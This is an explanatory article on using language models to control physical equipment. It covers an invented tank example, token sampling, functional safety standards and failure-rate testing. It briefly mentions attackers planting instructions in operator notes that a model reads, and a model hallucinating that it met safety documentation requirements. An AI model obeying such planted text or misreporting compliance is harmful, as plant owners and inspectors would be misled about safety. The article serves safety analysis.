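# Language models in physical control systems: probabilistic outputs and the demand for verifiable behaviour

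## What control systems must guarantee and what language models produce

A language model is a neural network that produces text, program code or commands one token at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution. A token is a unit of output, such as a fragment of a word, a number, or a coded movement of a robot arm. Language models began as writing tools, and some now control equipment. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the uses so far, which include planners that break a written goal into steps for a robot, vision-language-action models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot actions, and systems that write the logic of industrial controllers.

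Engineers responsible for plants, vehicles and robots must show in advance that a dangerous command will not reach the machine, a requirement that writing tools never faced. Du and Chan write that language models are slow and stochastic (their output varies by chance), while the systems around them depend on strict guarantees of stability and safety. They add that in the published work, more capable models frequently come with weaker formal assurance.

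### A feedback loop and a tank

Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, and most of it works through feedback loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the parts of a loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction to the process. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. A bad command therefore produces a bad result and also changes the state from which the next command starts.

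An invented example is a water tank with a base of 12 square metres, whose level must never exceed 4.0 m. The inlet valve has five positions, k = 0 to 4. Each step admits another 0.01 cubic metres of water a second, or 0.6 a minute, so with the outlet shut, position k raises the level by 0.05k m a minute. The valve can open to any position at once but closes by only one position a minute. Once a minute, a language model reads the level and any operator notes about expected demand, then proposes a valve position. An independent high-level switch operates a separate fast shut-off valve.

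Because the valve closes slowly, the tank is harder to control than it looks. Suppose the level is 3.6 m with the outlet shut, and the model proposes position 4. A minute later the level is 3.80 m. The valve can now close only to position 3, which brings the water to 3.95 m, and then to position 2, which brings it to 4.05 m. The level passes the limit in the third minute because of the mistake of choosing position 4 in the first, when the water was still 40 cm below the limit.

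In most plants, a programmable logic controller (PLC) would move that valve. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and sets actuators in a fixed, repeated cycle called a scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a tool for proving properties of PLC programs, describes the steps of a scan. The PLC copies all its input readings into memory at one instant, so they stay fixed while the program runs. It runs the program on those readings and writes the results to its outputs. Then it handles communications and resets a watchdog timer to confirm that the scan was healthy. A scan typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, so the tank's PLC completes 600 to 60,000 scans between proposals from the language model. It must have a valve position to apply even if a proposal is late.

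This regularity makes the program easier to check. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) sets out formally that a scan has exactly one result for a fixed choice of inputs, so the only unknown is which inputs will arrive. A proof over all possible inputs then covers every environment the PLC could meet. These inputs have to include history, though. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), on PLC programs written by language models, points out that parts of a program keep values from one scan to the next and that timers depend on elapsed time. A fair test therefore fixes the starting state, the sequence of readings and the passage of time.

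### Safety functions and two kinds of failure

Plants with serious hazards back up the ordinary controller with safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. NIST describes the usual design as sensors, a logic unit and a final element, such as a valve, that act together when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers often keep this equipment independent of ordinary control so that a fault there cannot disable it, although some newer products combine the two. In the tank example, the language model and the PLC belong to ordinary control, and the high-level switch and its shut-off valve perform the safety function. Standards grade safety functions into safety integrity levels according to how rarely they may fail.

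Safety engineers sort failures by cause. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines a random hardware failure in *Random Hardware Failure* as one that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded, for example because a contact has corroded or a spring has weakened. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the rate at which such relays fail may be predictable, according to *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary. That rate is enough to calculate how much a second relay would reduce the risk of failure.

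Systematic failures are not suited to that calculation. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines one as a failure related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. Peter Ladkin's mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems* quotes the notes to this definition in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. According to the notes, repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place, an engineer can bring on the failure by simulating its cause, and the causes include human error in writing the safety requirements and in the software.

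A real tank failed this way in December 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. According to *Buncefield*, the account by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), the level gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. while petrol was still flowing in, so the three alarms that depended on it stayed silent. An independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it failed because its check lever lacked the padlock needed to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. Over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The switch's failure did not depend on wear, so a new one fitted by the same people from the same instructions would have failed too.

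Software does not wear out either, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring its safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that the approach suits machine-learning models even less. A language model's errors can look random, since the same prompt may produce a safe valve position at noon and an unsafe one five minutes later. Yet no part has degraded, and a replacement server would behave the same way. The word "deterministic" in the official definition of systematic failure is an awkward fit, because when the output is drawn at random, the cause determines only the probability of failure. For practical purposes, the model's errors still belong with the systematic failures. Two copies of the model share the same faults, so adding a second copy does not provide the protection that adding a second relay does.

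### From scores to a valve position

At each step the network takes in everything in its context (the instructions, the level reading, the tokens produced so far) and computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's score, or logit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The software around the network then picks a token, either by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most probable. It adds the token to the context and runs the network again for the next one. Robot models can work the same way. OpenVLA, an openly available model, encodes an action with one token for each dimension of movement and takes the top-scoring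 token each time, as *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, explains that developers usually build in the random draw for text so that the same question does not always get the same answer.

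Suppose the tank's model chooses among five tokens, one for each valve position, with these invented scores:

| Valve position | Rise per minute, outlet shut | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 m | 0 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.05 m | 1 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 2 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.15 m | 4 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.20 m | 3 | 0.234 |

If the software samples a position at random, it proposes position 4 nearly one time in four, and at 3.6 m that position breaks the rule two minutes later. Position 3 is safe at 3.6 m, because the level can still stop at 3.90 m as the valve closes. At 3.8 m, the same position raises the level to 3.95 m and then 4.05 m. The level is part of the model's input and should shift the scores, but the softmax does not ensure that it shifts them by the right amount. Position 0, the safest proposal at any level, has the lowest probability of the five.

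The figure of 0.636 measures how strongly the model favours that token as a continuation of its context. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case on the gap between what generative models produce and what operations need. The models mostly produce high-probability continuations of patterns in their training data, whereas operations need actions that satisfy hard constraints, which training by imitation does not enforce.

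A token's probability might still serve as a warning if it tended to fall before a failure. Zollo and Zemel tested this in simulation on four robot models. They call a robot's confidence calibrated if, among the trials where its confidence is 80%, it succeeds in 80%. For two of the models, calibration error tended to be lower on tasks where the model succeeded more often. This pattern was less clear for the other two. OpenVLA's confidence became more informative until about halfway through its tasks, then stopped improving or became less informative. One reason is that a model can assign high probability to its next movement even after the task has irreversibly failed.

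Godwin (2026) found in *CalVLA* that token probabilities were less reliable. He ranked OpenVLA's simulated attempts by token probability to test whether the model was less confident in the attempts that failed. The unmodified model scored 0.4485, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Retraining on recorded successes and failures raised the score to 0.7327, while the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. Token probabilities can therefore carry some information about outcomes, but an engineer would have to establish how much for each model and task. Both studies also measured whether the robot finished its task, which it can do even if it hits someone's hand along the way.

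### Repeatable, correct and verifiable

Complaints that language models are "non-deterministic" tend to conflate three properties. A system is repeatable if it always gives the same output for the same input. It is correct if its outputs meet the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It is verifiable if someone can show, by proof or sufficient evidence, that it has a stated property.

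A repeatable system can be wrong every time. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by admitting small amounts of catalyst, and it was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were after any fault. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought they meant the values that the software sets, such as the position of the valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated, as it would have done on every rerun. The tank's model could also be repeatably wrong. Always taking the top token would make it nearly repeatable, though small numerical differences between runs can still change a close choice. With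 the scores in the table, it would then propose position 3 at 3.8 m every time.

A model can also be correct without being verifiable. If no input could make the tank's model propose an action that breaks the 4.0 m rule, the model is correct with respect to that rule, but its owner has only a record without overflows to show an inspector. A month of that record contains 43,200 proposals, all made under that month's conditions, so it does not establish that the model is safe under other conditions.

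A system can also be verifiable without being repeatable. Consider a controller that uses a coin instead of a model. Each minute, if the level is at or below 3.95 m, the controller tosses the coin and proposes position 1 for heads or position 0 for tails. Above 3.95 m, it always proposes position 0. The valve starts at 0 or 1 and the level starts no higher than 4.0 m. We assume that the sensor is accurate and that water enters only through this valve. The valve positions will vary from day to day, but the rule holds for every possible sequence of tosses. Position 1 adds at most 0.05 m in a minute, so a level at or below 3.95 m ends the minute no higher than 4.0 m, and a valve that never goes past position 1 can always shut by the next minute.

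A proof can also put a limit on a probability. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard randomised check for prime numbers, has at most a one in four chance per round of wrongly passing any given composite number. Twenty independent rounds reduce that chance to below one in a trillion.

### The missing specification and the unreadable design

Several writers attribute the problem to randomness itself. Shaw holds that the statistical basis of language models differs in kind from the nondeterminism engineers already know from embedded systems, and that it cannot support the hard assurances safety engineering needs. Dai and colleagues prefer generators that confine randomness to the starting point, partly because engineers can then replay and audit what happened. Randomness can leave an investigator unable to reproduce the minute before an overflow, and it makes one passed test weak evidence about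 the next attempt. But the coin controller is as random as anything in a language model, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to determine whether it is safe, because it comes with a written rule to meet and a design that a person can read.

"Never above 4.0 m" is a precise specification. The rest of the model's job, which is to read the operators' notes, allow for a dry weekend and do something sensible, has no such specification. If somebody could write one, there would be little reason to use a language model. Dai and colleagues write that prompts "are not enforceable constraints". An instruction to stay below 4.0 m may lower the score of position 4, but it leaves position 4 in the table. Programmers can also misread a written requirement, as the reactor's programmers did.

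Engineers can also check a conventional controller by reading its design. The rule "above 3.95 m, position 0" covers every reading above 3.95 m, so an engineer can verify it without testing any of them. Testing every case would also be easy, since a sensor with 4,096 distinct readings and a valve with five positions make 20,480 cases. For a language model, a prompt of 1,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible forms, too many to test, and no line in the network's weights corresponds to the 3.95 m threshold. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on automated driving, argues that the black-box character of AI components in general hinders the structural assurance that engineers apply to conventional ones. CISA and its partners treat it as an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be adequate for operational technology, and they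 advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there.

A language model can still propose valve positions. People who verify PLC programs cannot predict or inspect the plant's surroundings, so they prove the program safe for every input. They can treat the model's proposal as another input. If the logic between the model and the valve keeps the water at or below 4.0 m whichever of the five positions the model proposes each minute, the proof does not need to account for the model's weights or random draws. Guarantees for whole systems with a language model in the loop are still scarce, and Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

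## Deciding where a language model may act

An engineer who treats a language model's output as untrusted input must still decide what that output can change. The same probability distribution may produce a bad suggestion on an operator's screen or a bad command to a valve, but the operator can ignore the suggestion. The model's role also determines which standards apply and what evidence an inspector will ask for, so the engineer has to settle that role before choosing ways to control the output.

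### Five roles, by authority

The table lists five roles in order of authority over the running plant, with the tank as the example.

| Role | The model's job at the tank | What comes between the model and the water |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code or settings offline | Writes the PLC program or the alarm limits before start-up | Review, tests and proofs, with no deadline |
| Advising an operator | Suggests a valve position on a screen | The operator, who moves the valve |
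| Adjusting goals | Picks a target level once an hour | A conventional controller, which moves the valve |
| Commanding actuators | Proposes a valve position each minute | The PLC and any checks in its program |
| Performing a safety function | Decides when the fast shut-off valve must close | Nothing |

The tank's model commands an actuator, because the PLC applies its proposals without an operator's approval.

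When a model writes code offline, the engineer has to show that the finished program is right and can ignore how the model produced it. The model does not control the running plant, but its code may have a great deal of control over it. A mistake in the program for the shut-off valve would be a systematic fault in a safety function and would remain until someone found it. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) studied language models as aids to safety engineers using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between people and machines as well as in broken parts. They found risks both in the tool's behaviour and in the way engineers interact with it. They recommend validation and training, but write that researchers still need to test how well these work in practice.

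The errors of a language model that only advises reach the plant only through the operator. The engineer must therefore show that the operator can recognise bad advice and has time to refuse it. For this, the operator needs a level reading that does not come through the model and enough practice running the tank to judge the advice. At one suggestion a minute, an operator would see 480 in an eight-hour shift, and a dangerous one may not look dangerous, such as position 4 when the level is 3.6 m.

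If the model adjusts goals, the engineer has to show that the conventional controller obeys the rule for every target the model could pick. The PLC can help by rejecting any target above, say, 3.5 m, but a model that keeps changing the target within the permitted range could still make the level oscillate. The later section on filtering commands covers this stability problem.

For a model that commands actuators, the demonstration has to cover every sequence of commands it could send, as well as commands that arrive late or never arrive. This is feasible for the tank because there are only five positions and the physics is simple. It is much harder for a robot arm with seven joints that works near people.

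When a language model performs the safety function itself, nothing else catches its mistakes. The evidence must then show that the model will recognise the hazard and act on it as reliably as the required safety integrity level demands. This evidence is very hard to produce because engineers cannot read the network's design.

Two systems in the same role can still differ in how much authority they have. Dai and colleagues describe an autonomous system's authority along six dimensions: the range of its actions, its power to commit, its speed, how it can be overridden, how much one decision constrains the next, and how tight its guardrails are. A model that dims office lights commands actuators, but a poor choice doesn't limit its options a minute later. The tank's valve is slow, so each decision there constrains those in the minutes that follow.

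Dai and colleagues argue that greater autonomy needs more structure. For every increase in authority, they require each property that the engineer relies on to have a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person who takes over the problem. At the tank, the signal might be the number of proposals that the PLC rejects in a day. After ten rejections, the plant might return the valve to a conventional controller and call in the shift supervisor. Ten is an arbitrary figure, but someone would have to set the limit before the model went live.

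### The guidance of nine security agencies

The most direct official advice on language models in industrial plants is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies group uses of AI by the Purdue model, a long-established scheme that sorts a plant's equipment into layers, from sensors at the bottom to office networks at the top.

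| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models or to spot deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator displays | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
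| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data alongside business data |

According to the agencies, plants typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the lower levels. The tank's model works through a PLC at level 1, far below where language models are typically used. However, the table describes established and potential uses without forbidding others, and following the document is voluntary.

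The agencies' firmest statement is about safety decisions. Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false output that would leave operators acting on wrong information. They also expect automated decisions to change over time and AI to couple actions more tightly, making it more likely that one failure sets off others.

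Several of their other concerns apply to the tank even though its model makes no safety decisions. A model can become less accurate when the process changes. It may be too slow for strict timing requirements. Operators who rely on it may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The tank's model also reads the operators' notes, so an attacker could plant instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection.

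The agencies are less absolute about ordinary control. They ask owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. How much a person can do depends on when they intervene. If the model chooses position 4 at 3.6 m and an operator watching the tank's level orders the slow valve shut a minute later, the order comes too late, and only the independent shut-off valve can prevent an overflow. An operator at this tank therefore has to approve a command before the PLC applies it.

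Nobody could properly consider 1,440 approvals a day. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest adding points of human intervention that depend on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. Similarly, the tank's PLC could require approval only when the water is above 3.5 m, and begin closing the valve if none arrived. If the water starts at 3.5 m or below, a minute at position 4 followed by gradual closing brings it to 4.0 m at most. The operator would then see few requests, all at levels where a wrong answer matters.

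The agencies also say that owners should make sure any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and should set the performance and safety thresholds below which it does so. Owners should add the AI system's new failure states to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. In practice, the language model therefore does not replace the conventional controller. Someone must still build and maintain that controller and keep a crew able to work with it, and any comparison with leaving the model out should include this cost. The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established technology already meets the need.

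To keep attackers out, the agencies prefer arrangements that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI system persistent access back in. This is hard to reconcile with the tank's design, because a model in a remote data centre can still give advice but needs an inbound path to command a valve. An owner who wants the model to command the valve would have to run it inside the plant or defend a connection that the agencies would prefer to avoid.

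In their own, far more modest worked example, a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk of an error is replacing equipment too early.

### AI inside, beside and behind a safety function

Security agencies can advise, but the standards for functional safety determine what an assessor will accept. The international standards bodies set out the problem in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers know as TR 5469. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

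- AI inside a safety function, where it does some of the protective work.
- Conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control.
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions.

The tank has a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control. If a language model wrote the program behind the high-level switch, the plant would also be using AI as a design tool, and the switch would not be fully independent of language models, even though none ran in the plant.

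TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers engineers information rather than binding requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It lists obstacles to verification, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, and drift. Continued learning also makes verification harder, because each update moves the system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Its countermeasures include a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits and a mechanism that detects problems and switches to an alternative.

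The report also sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing standards can handle it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under those standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit them, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk as much as necessary. For class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. A language model that reads free text and decides what to do about it is clearly not class I. It might count as class II if an engineer defines its job narrowly enough, but the obstacles to verification suggest class III for most uses.

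The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can set requirements. Part 1 will contain them, part 2 will give guidance and part 3 will give examples. The German standards body DIN lists February 2025 as the start of its project for part 1. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC project record. The British standards body BSI says in its notice for part 2 that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. The three uses remain, but the one covering design and development now also covers verification. Part 2 is to apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, but BSI promises specific detail only on machine learning in general. Language models therefore fall within its scope but do not get separate treatment there.

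### IEC 61508 between two editions

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still the one engineers can buy and apply. Voting on the final text of part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project record for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

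In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition of the standard as not permitting any use of AI. Lundteigen argues that AI makes it difficult to achieve the correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour that the standard calls for in safety software. The wording of the 2010 edition is narrower than a general ban. Its table of software architecture techniques marks AI used for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, but a developer can in principle justify using a technique marked this way.

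The stronger obstacle is how the standard deals with systematic failures. In general nobody can quantify their probability, as IEC acknowledges in the February 2025 voting draft of part 3, which covers software. The standard instead lets a developer claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all of the standard's requirements, which are methods of specifying, reviewing, testing and documenting software. A developer who cannot apply these methods to a neural network has no basis for the claim, however well the network performs. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, another post to the safety mailing list, reports that none of his acquaintances working on the third edition sees a way for a deep neural network to satisfy part 3.

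The third edition will mention AI but will mostly refer readers to other documents. The summary of part 1 describes a clarification of AI as a "software technology class", with references to external guidance. In a 2025 draft of its scope, which BSI published for comment, part 1 covered class I software, and class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, but did not cover class III software. The voting draft of part 3, however, listed all three classes as within its scope. This difference matters for language models, so an engineer should check the published text before relying on either draft.

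A note in the draft of part 1 allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore offer a language model on a computer with a valid SIL rating. The rating would cover failures of the computer and would give a buyer no evidence about the valve positions that the model selects.

The tank's model can still operate, because these software requirements apply to safety-related systems, and the model isn't one as long as nobody relies on it for protection. If the risk assessment rates an overflow as unlikely partly because "the model will normally close the valve in time", the model has become part of the protection and needs the evidence required of a safety-related system.

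### Machinery, aircraft and road vehicles

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. Manufacturers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" must use an independent assessor rather than certify the products themselves. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These last two requirements would matter for a robot whose movements come from a vision-language-action model, even if separate equipment performed its safety functions.

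The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer might argue that the term does not apply to a language model with fixed weights, because the model learned its behaviour before delivery and does not change in service. An assessor might answer that the supplier replaces the model every few months. The Regulation covers machine learning in general and has no separate provision for language models.

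Aviation regulators have started with narrower kinds of machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, relies on engineers being able to trace code back to written requirements. Ladkin knows of no provision in DO-178C, or in its counterparts for cars and industrial plants, for code generated by a language model.

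Carmakers follow ISO 26262 for functional safety. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, a page by the consultancy Kugler Maag, predicts a third edition no earlier than 2027, with the software part adapted to machine learning. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. In February 2026, ISO listed proposals for a new version of it in parts, beginning with definitions and general requirements. These documents grew out of work on systems that recognise pedestrians and lane markings. A language model that plans a route or explains a manoeuvre raises other problems, such as instructions hidden in the text it reads. Of the rules and guidance here, only the nine agencies' document gives advice about language models by name.

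### Whether to prohibit or to confine

Ladkin would say that the question is already settled for safety-critical software. When an engineer called the replacement of conventional code by language models in such systems inexorable, Ladkin objected that the industries he knows work under standards that regulators enforce, and that IEC 61508 alone has over 50 documentation requirements for code. A language model might hallucinate that it had met them all, he wrote, but nobody would accept that claim. This is a good argument against accepting a model's own assurances, but a weaker one against model-written code that engineers have specified, reviewed, tested and documented themselves, since an assessor could examine that work like any other. Ladkin does expect a limited role for neural networks, and describes TS 22440 as setting out how "encapsulated" networks may be used in critical systems.

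*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) also recognises that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards. Its working group is more willing to look for a way around the problem, and proposes using alternative safety arguments. British regulators require a demonstration that a system is safe, which developers usually provide by following a standard. Where no standard exists, they can argue from first principles. The group recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty, and warns that its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. An engineer could use this approach for a language model, but would still need a sound argument that the system is safe.

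Others want to ban some uses outright. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), the robotics researcher Mary Cummings calls on governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. She wants this because she considers the technology inherently unreliable and unsuitable for any use that could lead to deaths. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) instead favours regulating military AI on the basis of technical knowledge.

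Dai and colleagues accept much of Cummings's diagnosis and extend it to other fields. They argue that handing control to a random generator increases exposure to catastrophe if nobody can model, bound and monitor rare failures. They still see a place for generative models, citing a 2025 laboratory study in which teams of AI agents ran a simulated supply chain at lower cost than human teams. They recommend that the generator make proposals and that a separate system with explicit constraints decide what to do with them.

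That answer works only if someone can specify the harm. At the tank, overflow means a level above 4.0 m, which a sensor can measure and a PLC can prevent. Nobody has to predict the model's hallucinations if every command that gets through is safe. For a weapon, the worst error is to attack the wrong people, and the command that does so may be identical in form to a lawful one. A filter could restrict the area or operating hours, but it could not check the choice of target without solving the problem the model was supposed to solve. Cummings's condition is therefore much harder to avoid for weapons than for valves. Many industrial jobs fall in between. A sensor can measure a robot's speed near a person, but it may not be able to determine whether the liquid in an unlabelled bottle is safe to pour.

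Confining a language model still leaves some risk, even where the harm can be specified. If the model often proposes dangerous commands, the plant depends more often on the equipment that blocks them, and that equipment can fail. At Buncefield, the ordinary gauge stuck and the independent switch failed the one time it was needed. An owner who gives a language model control of the valve therefore needs to know how often the protection will have to act and how likely it is to fail when needed.

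## Setting a failure target and testing against it

An engineer starts with the rate of overflows the owner can tolerate and uses it to decide how reliable the tank's high-level switch and shut-off valve must be.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. For functions that seldom have to act, Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, sets out the calculation behind IEC 61508. The engineer estimates F_np, the frequency of the accident with no safety function in place, and decides on F_t, the highest frequency that is tolerable. The function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) can then be at most

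PFD = F_t / F_np

Suppose the tank's owner could tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years, and the tank would overflow once every two years without the switch. The PFD can then be at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, which means the switch and valve may fail no more than once in 500 demands. IEC 61508 does not specify what is tolerable. Brown lists what the decision depends on, including the severity of the injuries, the number of people exposed and their views.

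The table below then gives the SIL. Its bands for rare demands match those in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), and its hourly bands match those in Daniels and Tudor (2022), *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

| SIL | Rare demands (at most about one a year): probability of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
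|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

A PFD of 0.002 puts the tank's switch in SIL 2. The hourly column exists because the division stops being useful when demands are frequent. If the water reaches the switch every day, a broken switch causes an overflow within a day, so overflows happen roughly as often as the switch breaks. The tolerable frequency of overflows is then the target for the switch's failure rate. One overflow in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10^-7 an hour, near the strict end of SIL 2.

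A language model can therefore change how reliable the plant's switch must be, even if the switch itself stays the same. If the model's mistakes raised the demand rate from once every two years to once a year, the switch would have to be twice as reliable. If demands came more often than once a year, the hourly column would apply.

IEC 61508 limits how low a demand rate an owner can claim to justify a cheaper switch. Brown explains that unless engineers have designed the control system itself to the standard, they cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. For the tank, that would allow a PFD of 0.011, which is SIL 1, and the requirement could not be relaxed further whatever the owner claimed about the model. Claims about human operators are limited too. HSE, the British safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed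 system fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. The later section on filtering commands explains how such layers combine.

### A test with no failures

The SIL applies to the switch. The owner needs to know p, the probability that one of the model's decisions fails. For the tank, a decision fails if a safe position was available but the model chose one after which the water would pass 4.0 m with the outlet shut, however quickly the valve then closed. Choosing position 4 at 3.6 m is a failure by this definition.

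If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n decisions in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.001, this probability first drops below 5% at 2,995 decisions, and for any larger p it is lower still. An owner who has seen 2,995 decisions in a row pass can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below 0.001.

In general the test needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

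because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure does not have to end the exercise, provided the tester planned for it beforehand and leaves the model alone afterwards. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 decisions for the same claim.

The tank's model makes 2,995 decisions in just over two days, but a test of that length supports only a weak claim. The model makes 525,600 decisions a year, so a failure probability just under 0.001 would still allow about 525 bad decisions a year, more than one a day. Not all of them would bring the water up to the switch, since the outlet is often open. To show that the model makes fewer than one bad decision a year, the owner needs about 1.57 million decisions without a bad one, which takes three years of running. In general, showing that something happens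 less than once in a given period takes three such periods without it.

For functions in continuous use, the same argument applies with hours in place of decisions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the amount of failure-free experience needed to support each limit at 95% confidence. The table shows these figures alongside the SILs.

| SIL | Clean demands | Clean hours | The same hours in years |
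|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 342 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

These figures are only enough to place a function at the less strict end of its band. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which covers evidence from operating history, uses the strict end as its target. Its figures, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, are ten times larger, except for one entry that looks like a misprint. The standard's third edition will revise that annex with new wording and examples, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

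The two middle columns involve very different testing times. A float switch that acts at most once a year would take at least 300 years to meet 300 real demands, but a technician can raise the float by hand 300 times in a week. Testing an hour of continuous operation takes about an hour unless a simulator can stand in for the plant.

### Ultra-high reliability is out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours. They calculated that if the probability of failure over a ten-hour flight is 10^-9, testing one copy of the system would take about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

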